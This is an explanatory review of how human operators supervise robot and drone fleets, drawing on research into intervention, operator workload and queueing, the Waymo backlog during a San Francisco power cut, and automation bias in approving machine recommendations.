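An operator can help a robot finish its task or make it drop the task for another. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) call the first "collaboration" and the second "intervention". In *Should we get involved?*, they compared the two in a simulation of robots doing nuclear clean-up work, such as mapping an area or moving barrels. They ran each combination of settings 40 times, with teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots.

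The table gives results from runs in which a central planner assigned the tasks. Each run had nine requests, and the team could complete at most seven.

| Average per run | No human involvement | Human helps with the assigned task | Human takes the robot for another job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, 4 robots | 5.85 | 6.37 | 3.85 |
| Completion time, 4 robots | 274 s | 247 s | 316 s |
| Requests completed, 8 robots | 6.45 | 6.65 | 6.35 |
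| Completion time, 8 robots | 244 s | 230 s | 272 s |

Bolarinwa and colleagues found that collaboration shortened completion time by about 21 seconds on average across all team sizes and both kinds of planner they tested, while intervention lengthened it by about 43 seconds. They recommend avoiding human intervention where possible.

No people took part, however, and the simulation's assumptions largely determine which kind of involvement looks better. The chance that a robot fails at a task is the robot's accumulated radiation dose plus the task's difficulty, divided by 200. Human help cuts the difficulty to a third. For a robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60, that lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 30%. The simulated operator never makes the task harder or takes too long to respond.

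The assumptions about intervention are equally one-sided. When the operator takes a robot, its original task fails and the planner has to reassign it, but the simulation gives no credit for whatever the operator wanted the robot to do instead. Taking drone 4 off its sector to rescue a hiker would count only as a failed search. The result therefore measures only how much an interruption disrupts the planned work, so we can't use it to judge whether the interruption was worthwhile.

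The simulation is more useful for showing how the loss from interventions depends on spare robots. Interventions reduced the number of completed requests by two with four robots, but by only a tenth of a request with eight, because other robots could pick up most of the abandoned tasks. The work still took longer with eight robots when operators intervened. An operator can therefore redirect robots on weaker evidence in a fleet with spare capacity than in one where every robot is essential.

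### Which changes are likely to help

The experiments with real operators suggest that people help most when the planner leaves out something important. In OPS-USERS, the planner left out the part of the map beyond the next four waypoints. For the underground search team, the software had created no task for the ground past a narrow gap. People helped less when the software already had the relevant numbers and the hard part was combining them, as in tracking several targets or sharing out 16 timed jobs.

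Whether operators help may also depend on the kind of change they make. The operators who did well in OPS-USERS chose tasks and places to search, then let the vehicles work out which of them should go. In the underground missions, operators directed robots that found their own way for 70% of mission time, and drove them remotely for only a couple of minutes per mission on average. In the Lego experiment, people had to match workers to jobs themselves, and they did so more slowly and less well.

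If an operator in the hiker search learns that one hiker was carrying a red tent, she might do better to ask for a second look at a clearing than to order drone 4 there. The planner can then compare the drones' battery levels and unfinished sectors. She should name a particular drone when her knowledge is about that drone, such as when she sees that drone 4's camera has fogged up.

This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly. The studies differ in robots, tasks and participants as well as in the kinds of change people could make. A better test would have the same operators supervise the same fleet, sometimes choosing what needs doing and sometimes choosing which robot does it.

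Even a well-informed operator has to be right often enough to make up for what is lost by switching. Suppose a good redirection gains 10 points, a bad one loses 10, and every redirection also loses 3 points to travel and disruption. The operator needs to be right more than 65% of the time to improve the fleet's results, or more than 80% if travel and disruption take away 6 points instead of 3.

None of the studies with real operators reports a success rate of that kind. OPS-USERS and the underground missions compare whole missions, so a few excellent changes could hide many harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues came closest, by running the robot forward both with and without each person's waypoint. With a good simulator, a fleet's managers could do the same for each occasion on which an operator changed a proposal, and learn which kinds of change were worth making.

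## How many decisions one operator can handle

An operator's good judgement about a reassignment is only useful if she gets to the request in time. The examples so far have mostly assumed that she answers in 20 seconds on average. With more robots, or more requests from each robot, an answer can take several minutes even if she thinks just as fast.

### The parts of a response delay

When the planner proposes sending drone 4 over the ridge, the operator first has to notice the request. If she is busy with drone 2's video, the request waits in a queue until she finishes. She then has to catch up on drone 4's situation, including how much of its sector is left and why the planner proposed the move, before she can decide and give the order. Each part of the delay needs a different remedy. For example, a louder alert may help her notice the request, but it won't shorten the queue.

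Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people each supervised four drones, which took off with their targets and routes already set. Unexpected events forced participants to replan seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another.

Each participant used one of four displays. The first was a table of the schedule, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them. The fourth gave no recommendations, but the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

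| Part of the delay | Average |
|---|---|
| Participant hasn't noticed that a drone needs help | 264 s |
| Drone waits while the participant helps another | 35 s |
| Participant works out a solution and sends it | 82 s |

These figures don't translate directly into real delays, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and it is unclear from the paper whether the averages are per problem or per session. The proportions are more useful. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

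Some of that may have been thinking time, because Cummings and Mitchell counted participants as unaware whenever a drone needed help and they weren't doing anything, even if they were studying the problem before touching the mouse. The researchers also couldn't separate regaining awareness from deciding, because they recorded when a person selected a drone but not when she had caught up with its situation.

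The display with recommendations did worst in the busier session, although it was meant to reduce workload. People using it kept rearranging the schedule to remove the busy periods it predicted. Removing one could create another, and while they were rearranging, they missed drones that already needed help. A planner that keeps offering small improvements to a fleet's assignments could distract its operator in the same way. But only three people used each display, so the ranking is uncertain.

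### Helping the operator notice

An alert can draw an operator's attention to a problem they haven't noticed. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems at the side of the screen. Participants either steered the robot continuously or gave it a series of waypoints. The robot sometimes got stuck, and it stopped after the last waypoint. Without an alert, people were significantly slower to deal with a stopped robot when using waypoints than when steering continuously. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

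The waypoints were meant to free people to concentrate on something else, and slower responses were a side effect. The delays lasted only a few seconds, but participants had just one robot to watch. An operator with six drones has more to watch and would probably benefit more from alerts. However, she would also receive more of them, and Goodrich and colleagues cite earlier evidence that false alarms can make warnings much less effective.

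Robots can also reduce the operator's work by working on their own for longer. In another experiment, 11 people commanded three robots that had to catch three opponents. A game of Tetris interrupted the operators at random, and they couldn't see or command the robots until it ended. In some versions, the robots could free themselves when stuck, or begin searching and chasing without an order. These abilities tended to improve the team's results.

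One version also let people send the whole team somewhere with a single order, and each robot then chose its own next move. People using it spent more of their time planning, and their robots found opponents more often during the interruptions. The study had few participants and changed several abilities at once, so it is hard to tell which ability helped most.

### Fan-out

The usual formula for how many robots one person can control is called *fan-out*:

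fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs the operator) + 1

The number of robots one operator can handle, called fan-out, depends on how long each robot can work acceptably on its own (its neglect tolerance) and how long the operator takes to bring its performance back to an acceptable level. Suppose a drone can search for 220 seconds on its own and then needs the operator for 20. The fan-out is 220/20 + 1, or 12. While the operator helps one drone, the other eleven continue working, and each needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before.

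That assumes perfect timing. The operator is busy every second, and no two drones ever need her at once. Cummings and Mitchell's correction adds the time a robot spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = time left alone ÷ (time with the operator + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 12 to 6.5. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from their busier session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% with the veto display and by as much as 67% with the others. Software that arms and fires by itself leaves the operator less to do, but she may still not notice when a route needs changing.

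The correction is circular because waiting time depends on how many robots share the operator, so a designer needs to know the size of the fleet before using the formula to find it. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays with four drones, and the delays with eight could be much longer. They present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

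Operators may also change how they work when they have too much to do. Goodrich and colleagues used a related model to predict how well 23 people would direct three robots to a series of goals, assuming each person would attend to the robots in turn. In the most complex maze, people who had to drive two or three of the robots by hand did better than predicted. They spread the robots around the maze and guided whichever was close to a goal, ignoring goals far from any robot. When a new goal appeared, they reconsidered which robots should go where.

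In effect, those operators were retasking robots to reduce their own workload. A search team could do the same by placing drones across the forest and sending each one only to nearby heat signals. But some signals would then go uninvestigated for a long time, and one of them might come from a hiker.

### How many robots people have managed

Cummings and Guerlain studied something close to pure retasking. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which they could redirect in flight to urgent new targets, while doing other tasks. The missiles flew and navigated themselves. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) summarises the result: operators could control up to 12 missiles, but performance fell at 16.

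Twelve may not be a reliable limit even for that task. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested earlier findings about missile load by giving 42 students the same three numbers of missiles. A decision aid was useful, but the experiment did not confirm the earlier estimates.

Adding robots can stop improving results before the operator is obviously overwhelmed. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme had 64 people direct two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles to collect objects from a building within eight minutes. Any vehicle still inside at the end was lost. Participants collected more objects as the team grew from two vehicles to six, but the difference between six and eight was not significant. They also lost more vehicles with six than with two or four.

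Three of the four groups had automated help. For one, software suggested answers to a map puzzle that stood in for identifying an object, and it was right about 70% to 75% of the time. For another, idle vehicles chose their own destinations and set off after 15 seconds unless the participant overruled them. In the last minute, the vehicles also chose their own exits. Only the third group, which had both kinds of help, collected significantly more objects than the group with none. Neither kind of help significantly reduced the number of lost vehicles.

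That experiment scored teams by the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost. If losing a vehicle were as bad as losing five objects, the best team might well be smaller than six. A single maximum number of robots doesn't show how lost vehicles were weighed against collected objects.

Crandall and colleagues therefore built a simulation from records of the unassisted sessions. It models how vehicles behave with and without the operator's attention, which vehicle she chooses next and how long she takes to choose it. For each team size, the simulation closely matched the number of objects people had collected. It slightly overestimated losses for the larger teams, probably because the records held too few examples of the last-minute decisions that save vehicles. A model like this could estimate what a seventh drone would add if the fleet has already produced enough records.

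The number of robots a person can manage depends heavily on what each robot needs from her. The table combines results that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, the result from Crandall and colleagues, and one from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. In the last of these, an experienced operator only had to monitor the drones' condition.

| What the operator had to do | Robots per operator |
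|---|---|
| Navigate small drones and operate their sensors | 1, or 2 with reliable automation |
| Supervise an attack on air defences and replan | 5 |
| Direct vehicles collecting objects from a building | 6 |
| Set goals for munitions that coordinate themselves | 8 |
| Redirect missiles in flight | 12 |
| Monitor the condition of drones | 15 |

The figure of eight is a projection that assumed abilities the munitions didn't yet have. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also doubt that such results are directly comparable, because the studies differ in how they define control and how much they automate. They warn that approval mode could overload an operator controlling many drones, since every change adds a task for her. In one study they review, people with little to do performed well with any of the decision aids, and performance fell only when the workload was high.

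### The 70% threshold

Measuring how busy the operator is avoids some of these difficulties. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including the missile experiment, in which performance was significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70%. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings also use the operator's busy time as a stand-in for workload in a simulation in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*.

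The threshold is a reasonable planning figure, but these studies don't show that being busy causes poor performance. An operator who makes mistakes has more problems to fix, so poor performance can also raise utilisation. The measure treats all busy time alike, although ten minutes of comparing search plans is probably more tiring than ten minutes of simple confirmations. It also leaves out watching, which is most of the job in exception mode, so an operator could be at 30% utilisation and still have no attention to spare.

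There is, however, a good reason to leave operators some idle time, which is that requests don't arrive at convenient intervals.

### A queue with one operator

Engineers often study this with queueing models like the ones used for shop counters and telephone lines. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, for instance, covers an operator who supervises a mixture of air, surface and underwater vehicles. In the simplest version, one operator answers requests in the order they arrive, and

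mean total delay = mean decision time ÷ (1 − utilisation).

The total time for a request includes both the wait and the decision. If a decision takes 20 seconds on average, the operator can answer at most three requests a minute, so her utilisation is the number of requests per minute divided by three.

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Mean total delay | Same, if every decision takes exactly 20 s |
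|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 s | 30 s |
| 2.1 | 70% | 67 s | 43 s |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 s | 110 s |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 1.5 to 2.1 requests a minute adds 27 seconds to the average delay, and a further increase to 2.7 adds 133 seconds. Beyond about 70% utilization, each extra request makes everyone wait much longer, although there is no sharp threshold at that point.

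The third column assumes that decision times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The last column shows how much shorter the queue would be if they didn't vary at all. Real operators probably fall between the two. Both columns assume that requests arrive independently, at a steady average rate, and that the operator works at the same speed however long the queue is.

The model also shows what is wrong with treating fan-out as a target. A drone that works alone for 220 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention makes a request every four minutes. Twelve such drones make three requests a minute, which would keep the operator busy all the time. To stay below 70% utilisation she could have eight drones, and to stay at 50% she could have six. (If the requests come only from the drones, the line can't grow longer than the fleet, because a waiting drone doesn't ask again.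 But new heat signals can keep appearing whether or not she has dealt with the last one.)

In some cases even 70% is too high. Suppose, as before, that the operator's decision is worth 20 points more than the planner's and each second of delay loses 0.5 points. Asking her is worthwhile only if the average delay is under 40 seconds, so she must receive fewer than 1.5 requests a minute. At that rate she would be idle more than half the time. Giving her more drones, as a manager trying to cut costs might, would add requests and make her answers too slow to be worth waiting for.

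### Sharing requests among several operators

Suppose two operators each receive 2.1 requests a minute from their own drones and take an average of 67 seconds to answer. If they share one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the average falls to 39 seconds, because neither operator is ever idle while requests wait for the other.

Sharing requests between operators only works if they can answer each other's as fast as their own. An operator who hasn't been following a drone has to find out what it was doing before she can decide whether to move it. If sharing adds three seconds to each decision, the average delay rises to 65 seconds, which almost eliminates the benefit. If it adds five seconds, the average delay is 107 seconds, and the operators would do better to keep separate fleets.

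So sharing is better suited to requests that a newcomer can understand from one screen, such as whether a camera image shows a person, than to reassignments that depend on the history of the search. Two operators could each decide on reassignments for their own drones and share a common list of images to check.

### When the requests arrive together

Suppose an operator receives 60 requests in an hour and needs an average of 20 seconds to decide each one. If they arrive independently, she answers each one an average of 30 seconds after it arrives and is idle two-thirds of the time. If all 60 arrive at once, the average delay is just over ten minutes, and she answers the last one after 20 minutes. Sharing requests among operators doesn't solve this, because ten operators who receive 600 requests at once would be just as slow.

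On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic signals. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask for remote confirmation before it continues. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Because one power cut had caused all the requests for confirmation, so many arrived together that a backlog formed, and slow responses added to the congestion.

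SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That may be the number of stoppages rather than separate cars, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the city. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

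The confirmation requests were about crossing a junction, which is one step within a trip, rather than about retasking. They still created the same problem as approval mode, because a car stayed where it was until it got an answer. Waiting for approval may do little harm when a drone still has a sector to search, but a car waiting in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the industry's standard for automated vehicles should set a minimum for what counts as safe when a car can't continue. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't should arguably have a lower autonomy rating. If a car could always pull over while it waited for an operator, a slow answer would delay its passenger but obstruct fewer other people.

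Humans later decided to retask the cars. After city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused service in the area and ordered the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. According to Fortune, the pause lasted from Saturday evening to Sunday afternoon. The single order to the whole fleet achieved what thousands of separate answers couldn't, because parked cars had no more junctions to cross.

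Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software fault, because the company couldn't help so many robotaxis at once. Suspending service early could have limited the backlog of requests, which grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them and takes time to clear even after the rate falls. But it would also have taken cars out of service that were still crossing dark junctions without difficulty, and Waymo couldn't have known at first how long the outage would last.

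Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received. He also suggested that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have been inadequate, which could cause even longer delays than a staff shortage would. The backlog Waymo described could have come from poor sorting, too few staff, or both.

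Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fourth car's request achieves nothing until the three in front have moved. A system that treats each car as independent can't identify which answer would free the most traffic, so staff may spend time on cars that still can't move. The same problem arises in a drone fleet if several reassignments depend on one drone leaving its sector first.

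### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, which helps more than answering each one slightly faster when thousands of cars might send them. It also means fewer human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic. Waymo doesn't report how often a remote worker's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

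At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials also complained that Waymo responded unacceptably slowly to the emergency services, once taking almost an hour, and that police and firefighters had to move its cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised and agreed that the city relied too much on emergency workers to move the cars. The company said it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most important problems first.

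Prioritizing requests this way can move a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the line, but it doesn't let staff answer more requests per hour. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors when the company would expand its capacity, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote operators it had for each car. Without those figures, the supervisors couldn't work out how large an outage would cause another backlog.

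## Automation bias in approving new assignments

An operator with time to spare can still approve a bad reassignment. She may have heard the ranger's radio call about the forestry camp and still accept the diversion of drone 4, because the software has already picked a drone and drawn a route. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume that all is well when the machine gives no warning, without enough checking. Approval and veto modes both need a person to catch the planner's mistakes, so automation bias weakens both.

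### Bad proposals, missed problems and reasonable trust

Accepting the diversion despite the radio call would be an *error of commission*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An *error of omission* is a failure to respond to a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If drone 2's camera passes over a red jacket and the software doesn't recognise it, the planner proposes nothing, and the operator may never look at the video. Requiring her approval can't prevent this error, since there is no proposal to reject.

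*Complacency* means checking too little, whether or not anything goes wrong. An operator who accepts ten good proposals without checking them has been complacent but hasn't made an error.

Accepting a proposal despite some doubt can also be reasonable. Suppose 95% of the planner's proposals are good, and a quick look at the thermal image tells the operator correctly 80% of the time whether a signal deserves a visit. If she looks and thinks it is a rock, the proposal still has an 83% chance of being good, provided her mistakes are unrelated to the planner's. She should probably accept. If instead someone radios that it is a rock, and such reports are wrong 1% of the time, the chance falls to 16% and she should refuse. Her acceptance is biased if she had strong evidence like that, or could easily have got it, and didn't use it.

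Alberdi (2009) warns that even the word "over-reliance" can suggest a misunderstanding of why people make these errors. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

### Working with and without an aid

To measure how much an aid changes people's vigilance, researchers need to compare the same events with and without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that did this with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map.

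Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
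| 6 events that the aid didn't announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of about 6 follows from the totals, since students without the aid had no directives to follow.)

Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it didn't announce, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The aid still raised the overall score by five events, because it was right most of the time. If a mistake on the 12 failure events had mattered twice as much as a mistake on the others, the students would have done better without it. A search team therefore needs to know how serious the planner's rare mistakes are, as well as how often it makes them.

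The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were. They still followed most of its incorrect directives, so simply warning operators that a planner is unreliable may not make them check it.

Cummings (2006) appears to describe the same experiment in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, where she writes that 39 of 40 people committed errors of commission and almost always followed wrong directives. The figure of 39 out of 40 is close to Skitka's data, in which only one person followed none of the wrong directives. "Almost always" is too strong, because fewer than a quarter of the students followed all six.

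### Why people don't check

A person who follows a bad directive may not have checked the evidence against it, or may have checked and still trusted the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. She asked the students 18 times which engine they would shut down, each time giving them different figures for how reliable each source was.

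On average, the students had no preference for the computer and usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the earlier experiment probably hadn't checked the gauges, since the students gave the gauges due weight when both sources were equally prominent. This is reasonable, but answering a written question is very different from glancing at a gauge while steering. Many of the students also leaned somewhat towards the computer or the gauges, which the average hides.

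If the main problem is that operators don't look at the evidence against a proposal, the approval prompt should show that evidence next to the accept button. A map of drone 4's route could show the forestry camp beside the heat signal. Somebody would first have to add the ranger's report to the map, which takes a few seconds, but then the operator wouldn't have to remember it.

The students who had the aid checked the gauges less, but they were not measurably better than the others at the main task of following the moving target, and they found the experiment just as difficult. These results weaken an obvious explanation for the missed checks, which is that people use the aid to free their attention for something else. An operator with six drones might gain more, because she has more to do with any attention she saves.

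Being busy can also make people accept advice that they don't trust. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite work by Biros and colleagues in which people with a heavy workload relied on automation even when their trust in it was low. A manager therefore can't assume that an operator who accepts every proposal trusts the planner.

People may also feel that checking is partly the machine's job. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match) and miss more unannounced events (0.44). They answered the questions after the session, so some may have been making excuses for errors they already suspected.

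Adding a second person may not prevent these errors, because two people can leave the checking to each other. Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in either kind of error. However, the pairs had some disadvantages: the second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, and only the first could press the buttons. A second operator whose only job was to question the planner might be more useful, but would double the staff needed for each decision.

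### Aids for command decisions

Reassigning robots resembles a military task in which a commander decides which unit should engage which target. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an experiment in which 18 people did a simulated version of this task with automated aids. One kind of aid organised relevant information and left the choice to the participant. Three others recommended decisions, with differing amounts of help. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

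People decided faster with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. At 60% reliability, errors hurt performance with both kinds of aid. If designers can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations, Rovira and colleagues advise them to give people information support or another way to inspect the raw data.

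For the hiker search, the equivalent would be a table of each drone's flight time, remaining charge and unsearched ground, without a recommended drone. The operator would take longer to decide because she would have to compare six drones herself. The result is also less relevant to a planner that errs once in a thousand proposals, because an operator who compared all the drones every time would nearly always reach the same answer as the planner.

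Cummings thinks automation bias is especially harmful when people have little time and many possible solutions, as in emergency route planning and resource allocation. Operators can't examine all the alternatives, so they are tempted to accept the one on the screen. Cummings argues that designers should sometimes give operators a higher workload to keep them involved in the decision, because an efficient system can still make the wrong choice.

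Cummings also suggests that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their actions. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when the person was in sight, but only 35% refused when the person was elsewhere and out of contact. These experiments concern distance and obedience to a human, so they support her suggestion only indirectly. An operator who moves an icon out of a sector may think less about the hiker who could be lying there, but the operator would be just as far from the hiker without a planner.

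### More automation and worse failures

Errors like those in Skitka's experiment might get worse as the machine takes over more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to test this. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it left people less aware of the situation, and they performed worse when the automation failed.

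The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the hiker search, software that marks the heat signal as a possible person is analysing information, while software that proposes sending drone 4 is selecting an action. Replan prompts are therefore the kind of automation that seems to cause the most trouble when it is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this conclusion in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested the predictions with experienced operators in realistic plant simulations and did not find the trade-off. Most laboratory experiments use simpler tasks and participants with at most a few hours of training. Plant operators have years of experience and can often learn about a fault from several instruments, so an automation failure may leave them less helpless.

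Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the plant study was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used, its measure of situation awareness and its lack of a measure of routine performance. They also thought it might have been too small to detect the effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the original theory some support. Without a measure of routine performance, it is hard to tell whether the automation brought the benefit that was supposed to accompany worse human performance when it failed.

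Kaber raised a different concern, that individual experiments on levels of automation have produced inconsistent results. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that Onnasch and colleagues had used reasonable criteria to select their 18 studies, but argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. They therefore prefer to study each complex setting and build design principles from what they find.

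Their argument is a good reason to be careful about applying the average of 18 experiments to a nuclear plant, but it is less clear that it applies to a small drone fleet. A volunteer watching six drones from a truck has one screen, a few days' training and no colleagues with other instruments, so she may have more in common with the laboratory participants. A large fleet with experienced staff in a control room would be harder to predict. Neither side tested people approving changes to a robot's task.

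### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known examples of automation bias in the field come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three people. In the mode Cummings describes, Patriot's software chose a response and operators had ten seconds to veto it. She adds that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training in a very complex system.

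A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found further causes. The software classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge automatically, was apparently not working. The battery was also operating without communications that could have told its crew more about nearby aircraft. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

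It is unclear how far automation bias explains the Tornado's loss, because a crew that wanted to check the classification would have found little evidence against it, and the missing identification signal seemed to confirm it. The crew's check was not independent of the software's classification, since both depended on the same broken signal. Telling the crew to trust the machine less would not have repaired the equipment or put the battery in contact with anyone who knew where the Tornado was.

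People can also misread a display that makes no automated recommendation. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, when it was climbing. Cummings blames a display that didn't show how fast the altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out from separate readings in the middle of a battle. Removing the planner's proposals would not help an operator who can't read the underlying data.

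A fleet that used veto mode could reproduce several of the Patriot problems at once. If drone 4's reported position is wrong, the planner may propose the wrong diversion, and the map will make the proposal look sensible. An operator with ten seconds left would need a second source, such as drone 3's camera, to notice the error. Designers should therefore require active approval wherever no independent evidence is available within the veto period.

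### Experience and the opposite error

Experience with AI may change how people treat its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

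This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could take people from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Their participants were also members of the public, without a fleet operator's training or responsibility.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced group's from 82% to 46%. Reading a mammogram differs from reassigning a drone, but these radiologists were misled even though they were professionals who could see the original image beside the suggestion.

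The opposite error is to ignore good proposals, which people may do after seeing the software fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. An operator who remembers the planner sending drone 4 to a warm rock last night might refuse tonight's diversion, even if the planner has been right every other time.

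When a planner is reliable, refusing too many of its proposals can do more harm than accepting them all. Suppose again that a justified diversion gains 30 points, an unjustified one loses 20, and 90% of proposals are justified.

| Operator's behaviour | Average score per proposal |
|---|---|
| Judges every proposal correctly | 27 |
| Accepts everything | 25 |
| Refuses every bad proposal and one in five good ones | 21.6 |

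The last operator never makes an error of commission, yet she does worse than one who accepts every proposal without looking. But if only half the proposals were justified, she would average 12 points and the operator who accepts everything would average 5. A low rate of commission errors is therefore a misleading target unless managers also count the good proposals that operators reject.

Researchers can miss extreme cases when they remove outliers. Rebensky and colleagues compared manual control, advice, consent and veto in a simulated drone mission, with each participant using all four. Before the analysis, they removed six of the 49 participants because their trust ratings, or the number of pictures they took by hand (treated as a sign of distrust), were far from average. Removing them makes the averages steadier, but those six may have been the operators most likely to accept everything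 or override everything.

### Training and accountability

Telling people about automation bias prevents some of the errors it causes. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told another that they must verify every directive, and taught a third about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.31 for the group told to verify and 3.84 for the group given the usual instructions. The explanation therefore reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but people still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and errors of omission didn't decrease.

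Skitka also added the word "Verify" to each directive for half the participants, with no effect. This would be the easiest remedy for a fleet, since the word takes almost no time to read, but people seem able to see it without verifying the directive. The results cover only errors of commission and omission, so they don't show whether the better-trained students also rejected more good directives.

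Practice with failures is a stronger form of training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the information behind its later advice. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. A search team could include a few bad proposals in its exercises, such as sending a drone without enough charge to return, and show operators afterwards which ones they accepted. This would slow a real search only through the extra checks it encourages.

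Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed similar demands on airline pilots flying aircraft with computerised displays. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

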